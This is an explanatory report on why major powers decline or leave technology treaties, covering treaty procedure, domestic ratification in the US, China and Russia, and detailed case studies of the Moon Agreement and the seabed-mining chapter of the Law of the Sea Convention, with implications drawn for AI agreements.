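# Why technology treaties fail to win major powers, and what that implies for AI agreements

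## How states join treaties, and what it means for a treaty to fail

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law on those that join it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, governments have used treaties to limit or share control of powerful technologies, including nuclear and biological weapons, spaceflight, deep-sea mining and ozone-destroying chemicals. Some of these treaties now have nearly every country as a member. Others took years to negotiate and then failed to attract or keep the few states whose conduct they were meant to govern, mostly the United States, Russia (earlier the Soviet Union) and China. This report calls these states "major powers" because each leads in the technology concerned, so its absence defeats the treaty's purpose. By contrast, a country with no space programme gives up nothing by joining a treaty on lunar mining,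 and its membership does not change what happens on the Moon.

The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed agreements to limit or inspect the most capable systems. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The commitment a government makes by signing such an agreement is less obvious than it looks.

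### From negotiation to withdrawal

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (text published by the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets common rules for each stage of a treaty.

No state is bound by a treaty while it is being negotiated. Governments give their representatives "full powers", a document authorising them to negotiate or sign, though presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. The states then adopt the text, which fixes its wording. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must consent, but at an international conference two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A conference can therefore adopt a text over the objections of the states the treaty most needs, and those states are free not to join.

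The next step is signature. A signature alone can bind a state if the treaty says so, but large treaties on weapons and technology usually also require ratification, and signing one formally signals that the state intends to join. Under Article 18, a signatory need not yet obey the treaty, but it must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of it. For example, a state that has signed an agreement to scrap a thousand missiles need not scrap any yet, but a state that signed a promise to hand over a particular stockpile and then sold it would struggle to justify the sale. A signatory can end this duty without anyone's permission by making clear that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court.

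A state that has signed a treaty binds itself by ratifying it. For a treaty with many members, this usually means depositing a document with the government or organisation that keeps the official records. States that missed the signing can often "accede" later, with the same legal result. Many states join with reservations, which are statements that exclude or change the legal effect of particular clauses for that state. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty rules them out or they conflict with its purpose.

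Even a ratified treaty may not be law yet. It enters into force, or becomes binding among its parties, only when it meets a condition written in its own text, and these conditions vary widely. The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications and has been in force since 1984, but no major power is a party. A threshold that low risks producing a treaty that is in force but has little effect. The nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can block it indefinitely.

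Once a treaty is in force, parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). The treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent, although one of its rules can bind them if states come to accept it as customary international law.

A party may leave a treaty as its withdrawal clause provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no such clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

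### How the United States, China and Russia approve treaties

In the United States, the president ratifies treaties, though newspapers regularly report that the Senate has ratified one or refused to. Arthur Rynearson, who spent his career in the Senate's legislative drafting office, said in an oral history that "the Senate has no power to ratify treaties." The Senate gives advice and consent, which the president must have before ratifying, and a president who has it can still decline to ratify.

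The Senate consents to a treaty by a two-thirds vote of the senators present. If all 100 vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat a treaty that the other 66 support. Absences lower both numbers. If only 90 vote, 60 can approve the treaty and 31 can block it. Treaties can meet this threshold, and the Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty 88–0 in 1967. But neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so in practice every treaty needs votes from senators outside the president's party.

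A treaty can also stall long before any vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the president submits the treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee may report it to the full chamber or decline to act. If the committee reports it, the treaty still needs the majority leader to bring it up. Unlike bills, treaties do not expire when a Congress ends. They can remain pending for decades, although the committee has to report them again in each new Congress. Senators can attach reservations by simple majority, but a motion to postpone a treaty indefinitely, which would dispose of it for good, takes two thirds, as approval does. A treaty that half the chamber supports can therefore remain pending, because neither side has the votes to approve it or postpone it indefinitely.

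China's formal procedure looks similar. Under its treaty-making statute, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the State Council (the cabinet) concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president carries out its decision. Withdrawal follows the same route. But the most important decision probably comes earlier. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to People's Daily Online's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022).

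China ratifies treaties quickly when its leadership wants them. Its foreign minister signed the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement on 16 July 2026, and the Standing Committee voted to ratify it on 6 November, less than four months later (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China also attaches conditions when that suits it. When it ratified the 2025 convention founding the International Organization for Mediation, it declared that it would not take its World Trade Organization disputes there (IOMed, 2025). China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but has still not ratified it, and the Standing Committee is unlikely to be the reason.

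Russia ratifies a treaty by passing a federal law. *The Constitution of the Russian Federation* divides parliament into the State Duma, which has 450 deputies, and the Federation Council, which represents the regions. A ratification law needs a majority of all Duma deputies (226 votes) rather than two-thirds, and then goes to the Federation Council and the president. The Duma has still made presidents wait. Russia and the United States concluded START II, a treaty cutting their long-range nuclear weapons, in January 1993, but the Duma did not pass the ratification law until April 2000, and the treaty never entered into force. *START II* (2000), a page of the Federation of American Scientists, gives the votes as 288 to 131 in the Duma and 122 to 15 in the Federation Council five days later.

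### Agreements that bypass the Senate

American presidents can also make binding commitments through executive agreements, which are international agreements they conclude without a two-thirds Senate vote. According to Emory Libraries' guide to treaty research, presidents use them more often than treaties for that reason. Congress authorizes some of them by statute beforehand or approves them afterwards, by ordinary majorities in both chambers. Lawyers call these congressional-executive agreements. American law distinguishes executive agreements from treaties, but internationally both are treaties, because Article 2 of the Vienna Convention covers any written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation".

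A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal obligation, so no legislature has to approve it as a treaty, and a government that breaks it does not violate international law. The US State Department described the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment. Presidents like political commitments and executive agreements because they are quick to make, but the next president can usually drop either without asking the Senate.

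### Bargaining at two tables

Approval rules matter during the negotiation as well as after it. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a "two-level game". A negotiator needs a deal that satisfies both foreign governments and everyone at home who can refuse it, including legislators, ministries, industries, the armed forces and sometimes voters. Robert Strauss, who ran American trade negotiations in the 1970s, recalled spending as much time bargaining with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign partners.

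Putnam calls the range of deals that would win approval at home a government's "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. He also distinguishes cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a government signs in good faith but then cannot get approval at home. Foreign governments know this can happen, so they have less reason to make painful concessions to an American delegation if they doubt it can get the votes of 67 senators.

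Putnam's theory also explains how domestic politics can help an agreement succeed, as it did in his main example, the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument. Foreign pressure enabled it to win, and American officials had even invited their foreign counterparts to press harder. The leaders carried out nearly all of their promises without a ratification vote, since the Bonn package was not a treaty.

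A treaty can therefore face domestic opposition even in a country without a Senate. Chinese ministries and generals can presumably object to one too, but they do so in private, whereas outsiders can count US senators' votes and read their speeches. Explanations of why the United States refused a treaty will therefore nearly always rest on better evidence than explanations of why China did, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the Senate is the whole problem.

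### Four ways to fail

"The treaty failed" can describe quite different events:

- **Major powers never sign.** The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, meaning that they belong to no state and that all states should share in the benefits. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed out from the start.
- **They sign but do not ratify.** The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999, and neither country has ratified it.
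- **They join and later leave.** The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002.
- **They join a treaty that nobody can check.** The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has all three major powers as parties and no inspectors. The Soviet Union ratified it and went on to run a large secret weapons programme.

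The last of these is the only one that cannot be seen in a list of ratifications. The convention has no verification, which means ways for parties to check that others are keeping an agreement, such as sensors, declarations of what each side holds, and inspections. Without verification, a treaty can be signed by every state it was meant to include and still leave each party unsure whether the others are complying.

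A treaty that fails to win the major powers can still have an effect. The Vienna Convention, which sets out the rules for treaties, is an example. The United States signed it on 24 April 1970, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), and President Nixon asked the Senate for its consent the following year. The Senate has never given it, so the United States has not ratified the convention. Yet American officials and courts generally treat it as an authoritative statement of customary law, as NOAA, the US oceans agency, notes in its legal guidance.

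The Vienna Convention mostly wrote down what states already did, so the United States had to change little to follow it. A state outside a treaty may act as the treaty requires because it respects the rule, or only because it had no wish to do what the treaty forbids. Telling these apart requires evidence of what the government wanted at the time, which a list of the treaty's members doesn't provide.

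### Three explanations to test

Why do major powers refuse? People who write about these treaties tend to reach for one of three answers.

One explanation is domestic lobbying, in which an industry, ministry or campaign group that would lose from the treaty persuades enough people at home to block it. If that is right, treaties should fail where the groups that would lose are organised and strong, and pass where the affected industry is indifferent or stands to gain.

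Another explanation for why major powers stay out of a treaty is its text. Some treaties restrict future uses of a technology, including uses that nobody has yet tried and whose value nobody can estimate. A state that expects to lead in the technology may refuse to give up those uses, even if no lobby is pushing it to refuse. On this account, states should accept a ban on something they have already given up more easily than a limit on something they hope to do in twenty years.

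Disputes over verification are the remaining possible explanation for why treaties fail. A government needs strong checks to tell whether its rivals are cheating, but those checks also let foreign inspectors into places where it keeps secrets. A treaty may fail because no system of checks is both strict enough for governments to trust and limited enough for them to accept.

All three explanations sound plausible for any single failure, so choosing between them requires looking at the treaties that major powers joined as well as the ones they didn't. Lobbyists opposed some treaties that passed easily, and governments have accepted very intrusive inspections when they wanted the result.

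## The Moon Agreement and the dispute over lunar resources

The Moon Agreement is a 1979 treaty on what states may do on the Moon and elsewhere in the solar system. It has 17 parties, according to the United Nations' official record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979). Three major powers stayed out of it, although all three belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which covers much the same subject.

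### The Outer Space Treaty

American, Soviet and British representatives signed the Outer Space Treaty at the White House on 27 January 1967. Its parties may not claim sovereignty over any part of outer space, station nuclear weapons there or build military bases on the Moon. They also agree to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, as "the province of all mankind". The negotiators did not require any payment under that phrase or create an organisation to enforce it. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty unanimously, and the US Senate voted 88–0 in favour (Buono, *The Province of All Mankind*, 2025). The treaty has 116 parties (Secure World Foundation, 2025).

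Some scholars think the Outer Space Treaty passed because it required so little. Ground-based missiles were cheaper and more efficient than anything either superpower could have put in orbit, so neither gave up much by banning orbiting bombs. Buono thinks this view underrates the treaty, since developing countries fought hard over its wording and lawyers had spent a decade on its principles. But he also notes that two days before the Soviet ambassador signed, the Soviet military successfully tested a weapon designed to fly part of an orbit before coming down on its target.

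The treaty did not settle who would own material dug up on the Moon. It bars states from appropriating the Moon, but a government could read that ban as covering the minerals as well or only the land. Both superpowers later maintained that they were free to use what they found.

### From Argentina's draft to adoption

Within three years, astronauts were bringing rock back from the Moon. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) describes how developing countries came to fear that a few advanced states would take anything valuable. In July 1970 Argentina gave the UN's space committee a draft that dealt only with natural resources and called them the "common heritage of mankind", a principle that diplomats were then also applying to the deep seabed. Aldo Armando Cocca, an Argentine delegate, wrote the draft, and *Governing the Moon*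 (Buono, 2024) treats him as the treaty's most important author.

The superpowers' first reactions were nearly the opposite of what later events would suggest. *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022) recounts that the United States, which had itself proposed a treaty on celestial bodies in 1966, supported the Argentine draft. The Soviet Union objected strongly. Its own 1971 draft left out common heritage, and in 1973 its delegation argued that Soviet civil law had no such term as "heritage", so the word could have only a philosophical meaning.

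The United States also wanted the treaty to cover every celestial body, while the Soviet Union wanted to deal with the Moon first and leave the rest for later. In 1972 the United States proposed that states give sixty days' notice of every mission, and the Soviet Union refused. Fukushima and Akiyama trace the final wording on common heritage to a Brazilian compromise. In 1978 Austria turned the results of informal talks into a full text that every delegation could accept. The treaty covers the whole solar system apart from the Earth, so "the moon" in its articles includes asteroids, and it requires no advance notice. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 5 December 1979.

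Either superpower could have blocked the Moon Agreement, because the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, where states negotiated the text, works by consensus. Neither did. The committee had grown from 24 members in 1959 to about 50 in 1979, and many of the new members were recently independent developing countries that wanted a share of any resources found on the Moon. Fukushima and Akiyama argue that the number of these countries created pressure for a treaty, while the consensus rule pushed every delegation to keep trading concessions until nobody objected.

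This explains the pressure on the superpowers better than it explains why they gave in, since they had vetoes like everyone else. My best guess is that they gave in because they lost little by it, not out of principle.

A state that blocks a text after nine years of talks is publicly blamed, but it loses nothing by letting the text pass and then not signing, because adoption binds nobody. The vague wording also made consensus easier, since each delegation could interpret "common heritage" in its own way. Consensus in a committee like this is therefore weak evidence that any state will join. The five ratifications that brought the Moon Agreement into force came from the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and Austria, none of which had a lunar programme.

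### What Article 11 requires

Nearly all the later argument was about Article 11, which has eight paragraphs:

1. The Moon and its natural resources are "the common heritage of mankind". The phrase has no separate definition. It "finds its expression" in the rest of the agreement, and in paragraph 5 in particular.
2. No state may appropriate the Moon by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. This repeats the Outer Space Treaty.
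3. No state, organisation, company or person can own the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". Putting a base or a machine on the ground creates no title to the ground. All of this is "without prejudice" to the regime in paragraph 5, which could presumably grant rights that a miner would otherwise lack.
4. Every party may explore and use the Moon, on a basis of equality and without discrimination.
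5. The parties undertake to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of lunar resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".
6. Parties must tell the UN, the public and scientists about any resources they discover, as far as is feasible and practicable.
7. The regime's main purposes include safe development, rational management, wider opportunities to use the resources and "an equitable sharing by all States Parties in the benefits". Developing countries get special consideration in the sharing, and so do countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon.
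8. All activities involving the resources must be compatible with those purposes, and with a separate article that lets states collect samples.

Paragraph 5 is unusual because a government that ratified would be promising to help create a regime without knowing who would run it, how much it would take, or who would decide that mining was "about to become feasible".

### Two readings of the same words

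The State Department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, defended the treaty before a Senate subcommittee in July 1980. He argued that it placed no legal moratorium on mining and did not oblige the United States to join a later regime it found unsatisfactory. He also expected "common heritage" to develop a meaning for the Moon separate from its meaning for the seabed. The office of the treaty's leading opponent wrote the source for this account, L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), but it presents Owen's case clearly enough.

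The text supports him on the moratorium. Nothing in Article 11 expressly forbids mining before the regime exists, and the words "in place" suggest that material can become property once someone has removed it. O'Brien, who wants states to revive the treaty, reads it that way in *Beyond UNISPACE*, although he would require the regime's permission to remove the material. The space lawyer Carl Christol described a two-step process in which governments and companies could exploit resources freely until a later conference worked out how to share the benefits.

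Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had been the principal American negotiator on seabed resources for four years, opposed the agreement on behalf of the L-5 Society, a group of space enthusiasts who hoped to see people living in colonies built from lunar material. He told House legislators that Article 11 and the UN's 1970 declaration on the seabed were "virtually twins" (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). Diplomats had spent the years since then turning that declaration into a draft treaty under which an international authority with a one-country-one-vote assembly would control all mining, and Ratiner expected the same for the Moon. He also pointed out that the word used for "heritage" in several of the UN's languages is closer to "patrimony", which means property in most legal systems. If the resources belong to everyone, nobody can take them without everyone's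 consent.

By the 1980 hearings, Ratiner was making a narrower and stronger argument. Even if the treaty left the term's legal definition open, most governments already had a practical meaning in mind, and companies would not risk money on a lawyer's assurance that those governments were wrong. He proposed that the United States refuse to sign until the UN committee agreed on a protocol with a definition that protected American interests. Senator Adlai Stevenson asked whether the State Department could negotiate a good definition. Ratiner said no, but he thought the Senate should find that out before approving the treaty.

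Owen and Ratiner were largely answering different questions, so both could be right. Owen was describing what the United States would have to accept, and Ratiner was describing what other countries would demand. The United States could refuse to join a bad regime, but an American company would then be mining where most other parties thought it needed permission.

Supporters hoped to fix this by attaching a statement to the American ratification. *Moon Treaty Update* (Henson, 1980) reports that a Senate staff member replied that the international court in The Hague does not recognise such unilateral statements. The reply was overstated, since the Vienna Convention permits many reservations, but one country's interpretation of a phrase doesn't bind the other parties.

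### How uncertainty can stop a mine

A treaty could prevent mining without banning it if investors think a later regime might take their returns. Suppose, for illustration, that a lunar mine costs 10 to build and returns 15, and let *p* be the chance that a later regime takes the whole return. The expected return is then 15 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds the cost only if *p* is below one third. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected return is 12 and the mine is still worth building. At 40 percent it is 9, and the investor does not build, even though nobody has prohibited mining and the regime may never exist.

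Projects with thin margins are more vulnerable. If the same mine cost 14, a one-in-fifteen chance of losing the whole return would be enough to make the investment pointless. A regime that took only part of the return would do less damage. For an investor who cares only about averages, a certain loss of a fifth of the return is equivalent to a 20 percent chance of losing all of it.

The arithmetic also weakens Ratiner's argument. If the mine costs 20, nobody builds it under any treaty, and that was roughly the situation in 1980. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, told the senators that extracting lunar materials was technically feasible but that the economics were prohibitive. Staying out of the Moon Agreement would not have reduced *p* to zero either, because the Outer Space Treaty had left ownership unsettled and other governments could still have disputed a company's title.

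### The campaign in Washington

The L-5 Society had about 3,500 members when Ratiner testified in September 1979. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* put the figure at 4,000 the following year. That is tiny for a national lobby, but the society soon had larger allies. Leading aerospace companies took out advertisements against the treaty, and United Technologies and the Aerospace Industries Association opposed parts of it. At the July 1980 hearings, a witness for the American Mining Congress cited the experience of ocean mining firms to warn that ratification could hold back private investment in space.

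By March 1980, according to Henson, five members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had expressed serious reservations about the treaty, including its Democratic chairman, Frank Church, and the Republican Jacob Javits. No member of Congress had publicly supported it. Opponents within the State Department had written a memorandum arguing that the United States had "nothing to gain" from signing, and had started an interagency review.

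At the hearings, Owen conceded that there was no chance of the United States signing before the following year. Frosch described his attitude to the treaty as "massive indifference". He thought it would make little difference to NASA's programmes, but he preferred to wait until an activity was feasible before writing rules for it. Rules written early, he argued, might fail to protect national interests that nobody could yet foresee. Frosch had no mining interests to protect, and his objection was stronger than most of those the lobbyists raised.

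Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November. Officials in his administration soon considered the treaty a "dead issue", and the agencies never submitted their review, according to a trade-magazine report that L5 News reprinted as *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982).

Much of this evidence comes from the L-5 Society's own newsletter, which had an interest in promoting the society and gave it "all the credit" for the delay. But Time also reported that the society's doubts spread to companies and senators, and that President Carter then ordered a second look.

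### Did lobbying decide the outcome?

The Carter administration favoured the Moon Agreement but put it on hold after a lobbying campaign. The lobbying probably determined the timing of that decision, but the treaty had little other support in the United States. No American industry expected to gain from it, NASA's head didn't care about it, and the next president disliked the seabed treaty for similar reasons. Even if Carter had signed at once, he would still have needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, where no member publicly supported the treaty.

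The Soviet Union's refusal to join is much harder to explain by lobbying. It had no private mining companies or L-5 Society to lobby it, and it had objected to common heritage years before the American campaign began. Some American opponents called the treaty a conspiracy to serve Soviet interests. Christol rejected that allegation, and the Soviet refusal to join is a good reason to agree with him.

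Other countries with space programmes also held back. France signed in January 1980 and India in January 1982, but neither has ratified. American lobbying may have indirectly influenced them, since a state has less reason to bind itself while the leading space powers remain free. Venezuela, for example, indicated in 1980 that it would not sign unless the United States did so first. But a few thousand American enthusiasts can't plausibly explain the decisions of the governments in Moscow, Beijing, Paris and New Delhi.

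The Soviet government's aims are less certain. Its written objection was to a legal term, but it later allowed a text containing that term to pass. Fukushima and Akiyama conclude from the negotiating records that both superpowers thought parts of the draft could constrain their strategic and scientific interests. That seems right, but there is no Soviet counterpart to the July 1980 hearings to confirm it, and there is even less evidence about China.

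The text of Article 11 therefore explains more than lobbying does, but its limit on future uses cannot fully explain the outcome, because the Outer Space Treaty also limited future uses and the Senate approved it unanimously. In 1967, senators knew exactly what they were giving up, and the United States did not badly want any of it. Article 11 covered resources that might become very valuable, on terms that other countries would help write later. Verification was hardly an issue. The closest thing to a dispute over monitoring concerned the proposed sixty-day notice, which was dropped before the text was final.

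### National laws and the Artemis Accords

The international regime called for in paragraph 5 still does not exist. Some states that wanted space mining passed their own laws instead. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. Finnigan (2023) argues that such laws could become customary international law as more states copy them, and considers this route more adaptable than an international regime that could take years to negotiate. This route also favours whoever starts mining first, which Argentina and its allies were trying to prevent.

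The United States supported Cocca's draft in 1970. But in 2017, according to The Space Review, its delegation told the UN committee's legal subcommittee that talk of "common heritage" and similar concepts was more distracting than helpful.

In 2020 NASA and the State Department launched the Artemis Accords, a political commitment on how to behave on the Moon and beyond. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation under the Outer Space Treaty, which settles among themselves a question the treaty's negotiators left open in 1967. The Accords create no mining authority and no duty to share profits. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026 (Shaw 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

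Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012 and signed the Artemis Accords in 2022. Less than six months later, on 5 January 2023, it notified the UN that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. The withdrawal took effect a year later and reduced the number of parties from 18 to 17. According to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, no state had previously withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* describes the move as not entirely unexpected, given the country's interest in building a space industry. The Accords did not force Saudi Arabia to leave, since Australia belongs to both.

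The Artemis Accords have 78 signatories and the Moon Agreement has 17 parties, but this comparison makes the Accords look stronger than they are, because they are only a political commitment. The United States led the drafting of the Accords and supports them. The other two major powers, Russia and China, have signed neither agreement and are planning a lunar base of their own.

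## Seabed mining and the Law of the Sea Convention

In 1982 the United States refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of one chapter, on deep seabed mining. In 1994 other governments rewrote that chapter, largely to meet American objections. Most of the industrial countries that had stayed out then joined, but the United States still hasn't. The case is about as close as treaty history comes to an experiment on what happens when negotiators fix the part of a treaty that a major power disliked.

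Besides mining, the convention governs how far out to sea a country's laws apply, who may fish where, and when warships may pass through straits that border other countries. Part XI, the disputed chapter, deals with the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the convention calls "the Area". Parts of the Area hold potato-sized lumps of rock called polymetallic nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Mining companies are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, 4.5 million square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

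### What Part XI required in 1982

Part XI makes the seabed's minerals the common heritage of mankind, as the Moon Agreement does for the Moon's minerals. Part XI also spells out its mining regime at length, whereas the Moon Agreement left its regime for later. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the original clauses beside the later changes.

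The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls all mining in the Area. Every party to the convention is a member and has one vote in the Assembly, which elects a Council of 36. A company needs a contract from the Authority and sponsorship from a member state. Under Article 137, parties must not recognise anyone's claim to minerals recovered outside this system.

The 1982 text also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private applicant had to propose a site big enough for two mines, divide it into halves of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The Authority then chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. This gave the applicant a reason to divide the site fairly, but companies would also be paying to prospect for a competitor. Member governments had to finance the Enterprise's first mine through loans and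 guarantees.

The Enterprise would also need equipment, so each contractor had to promise to supply the technology it was using, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", if the Enterprise could not find an equivalent on the open market. If a supplier owned the technology, the contractor had to get the same promise from the supplier or not use it. The duty covered designs, manuals and training, and lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

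Countries that mined nickel, copper and cobalt on land feared that seabed mining would push down prices, so the convention capped output. The cap on seabed nickel in any year was the sum of two amounts, both taken from a trend line of world consumption:

- all of the growth in consumption over the five years before seabed mining began
- 60 percent of the growth since then.

Suppose consumption starts at 1 million tonnes and grows by 3 percent a year. Five years of growth comes to about 159,000 tonnes, and 60 percent of the next year's growth adds 21,000, so the cap in the first year of mining is 180,000 tonnes. The convention reserved 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise and limited any single operation to 46,500. The remainder would allow three full-sized private mines worldwide. The cap would rise each year and could last for about the first twenty years.

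The most unusual clause dealt with amendments. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, the parties would hold a conference to review the system. If the conference reached no agreement within five years, three quarters of the parties could adopt changes, which would bind every party once three quarters had ratified them. With 160 parties, 120 could impose new rules on the other 40. The changes would not affect existing contracts, but a government that joined could not know what rules its companies would face later.

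### Reagan's objections

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, when the convention was nearly finished, and ordered a review. In a January 1982 statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he said most of the draft was acceptable, set six objectives for the mining chapter and promised to support ratification if the conference met them. It did not, and on 30 April it adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against. The Soviet bloc, Britain and West Germany abstained, and France and Japan voted in favour.

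In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. In his statement, also at the Reagan Library, he objected that the mining rules would deter development, gave the United States too small a role in decisions, and allowed amendments to bind it without its approval. He also objected that they forced companies to transfer technology, might send money to national liberation movements, and did not assure future miners of access. But he conceded that metal markets did not justify seabed mining and that nobody knew when they would. So the United States gave up a convention it otherwise liked in order to protect a future use with no current commercial value. That fits the explanation based on future uses better than one based on lobbying by an industry with profits at stake.

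The United States also gave up little by refusing to join. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1983), Reagan again rejected the mining provisions but said the United States would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, as customary law. Congress had already passed a law in 1980 that let American companies get seabed licences from their own government.

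### The 1994 repair

By 1990 seabed mining looked even further off, and the collapse of communism had weakened support for an international state-run mining company. The convention was also approaching the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force. Nearly all of them came from developing countries, which might have to pay for the Authority without the richest states. The UN Secretary-General began informal talks that year. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an Implementation Agreement through a resolution whose stated aim was universal participation.

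Although its title refers only to "implementation", the Agreement overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict, and it lists paragraphs that "shall not apply". Its changes match Reagan's objections closely:

| Reagan's objection | 1982 text | 1994 change |
|---|---|---|
| The rules deter mining | Cap on nickel output; member states finance the Enterprise | No cap; "sound commercial principles" apply; no duty to finance the Enterprise, which must start with joint ventures |
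| The United States has too small a role | Major Council decisions need three quarters of the votes | Decisions need two thirds, and groups of large consumers, investors and exporters can each block them |
| Amendments can bind it without approval | Three quarters of the parties can bind the rest after a review conference | The review clause no longer applies; the Council must first approve any amendment by consensus |
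| Companies must transfer technology | Compulsory undertaking in every contract | The Enterprise buys on the open market; governments need only cooperate in helping it |
| Liberation movements could benefit | The Authority may share revenue with peoples who lack full independence | The wording stays, but a new Finance Committee must also agree by consensus on how to share revenue |
| Future miners lack assured access | The Authority selects among applicants when the cap binds | The Council must approve an application its experts recommend unless two thirds, including a majority of every group, reject it |

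Under the 1982 rules, it took ten states to block a major decision if all 36 Council members voted. Since 1994 it has taken three, if they belong to the same four-member group. The Agreement also offers a Council seat to the country that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force in November 1994, which was the United States. The 1982 text had promised a seat to the largest consumer of the minerals, which today would probably be China.

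The Agreement only partly fixed two problems. It kept the clause on peoples without full independence, although an American delegate on the Council could block any plan for distributing the money. Amendments to the mining rules can still bind every party once three quarters ratify them, if nobody on the Council objects first. The United States would therefore have a veto, but the president's delegate would exercise it. Reagan had asked that amendments require the Senate's advice and consent, which the Agreement doesn't guarantee.

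### Who joined

Germany and Britain had both refused to sign the convention in 1982. Germany joined in October 1994, less than three months after the General Assembly adopted the Agreement, and Britain joined in July 1997. China ratified in June 1996, France and Japan in the same year, and Russia in March 1997. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* recorded 153 parties to the Agreement in 2025, and the convention has about 170.

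Germany and Britain are the best evidence that revising the mining chapter persuaded states to join, since both had objected to the original chapter and joined soon after it changed. China and Russia are weaker evidence because both had signed the original text. States had a second reason to join in 1994, because the convention entered into force that year and a state outside it could not then sponsor companies for contracts with the Authority.

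### The Senate

President Clinton sent the convention and the Agreement to the Senate in October 1994. Republicans won control of the chamber the next month, and Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take them up. Richard Lugar, the Republican who became chairman in 2003, supported the convention, as did President George W. Bush. In February 2004 the committee voted 19–0 in favour, but the majority leader never scheduled a vote of the full Senate. The committee approved the convention again in October 2007, by 17–4, but the full Senate still did not vote on it.

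The Obama administration tried to win Senate approval for the convention in 2012. John Kerry, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, held hearings, but by mid-July 34 senators, all Republicans, had said they opposed the convention, enough to block it. Kerry put off the committee's vote, and the full Senate has never voted on the convention.

The Convention's text did not change between 2004 and 2012, so it can't explain why opposition grew. The more likely cause is that opposing international institutions became more important in Republican politics and agreeing with the Navy became less important.

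### Sovereignty, royalties and the Navy

A week before the 2007 committee vote, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* (Groves, 2007), which argued that the 1994 changes would not have satisfied Reagan. Reagan had publicly promised to support a treaty that met his objectives, which suggests otherwise. But he wrote in his diary on 29 June 1982 that he would not sign even without the mining provisions, which supports Groves. George Shultz, who became Reagan's secretary of state in July 1982, told Lugar in 2007 that the changes had made the convention acceptable.

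The diary entry is evidence against treating a government's stated objections as a list of what would win it over. Some opponents had always objected to the institution itself, and a better voting rule doesn't answer that objection. *Sea Law Treaty Sinks*, an essay from the Reagan years on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, described the negotiations as a scheme by "envious foreign nations" to make American companies mine the seabed and then give away the proceeds.

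The sovereignty argument was weak about the deep seabed, because the United States has never claimed to own it, but stronger about disputes. Parties to the convention accept compulsory arbitration or court rulings on many subjects. They can exempt military activities, but opponents doubted that a tribunal would let the United States decide for itself what counted as military.

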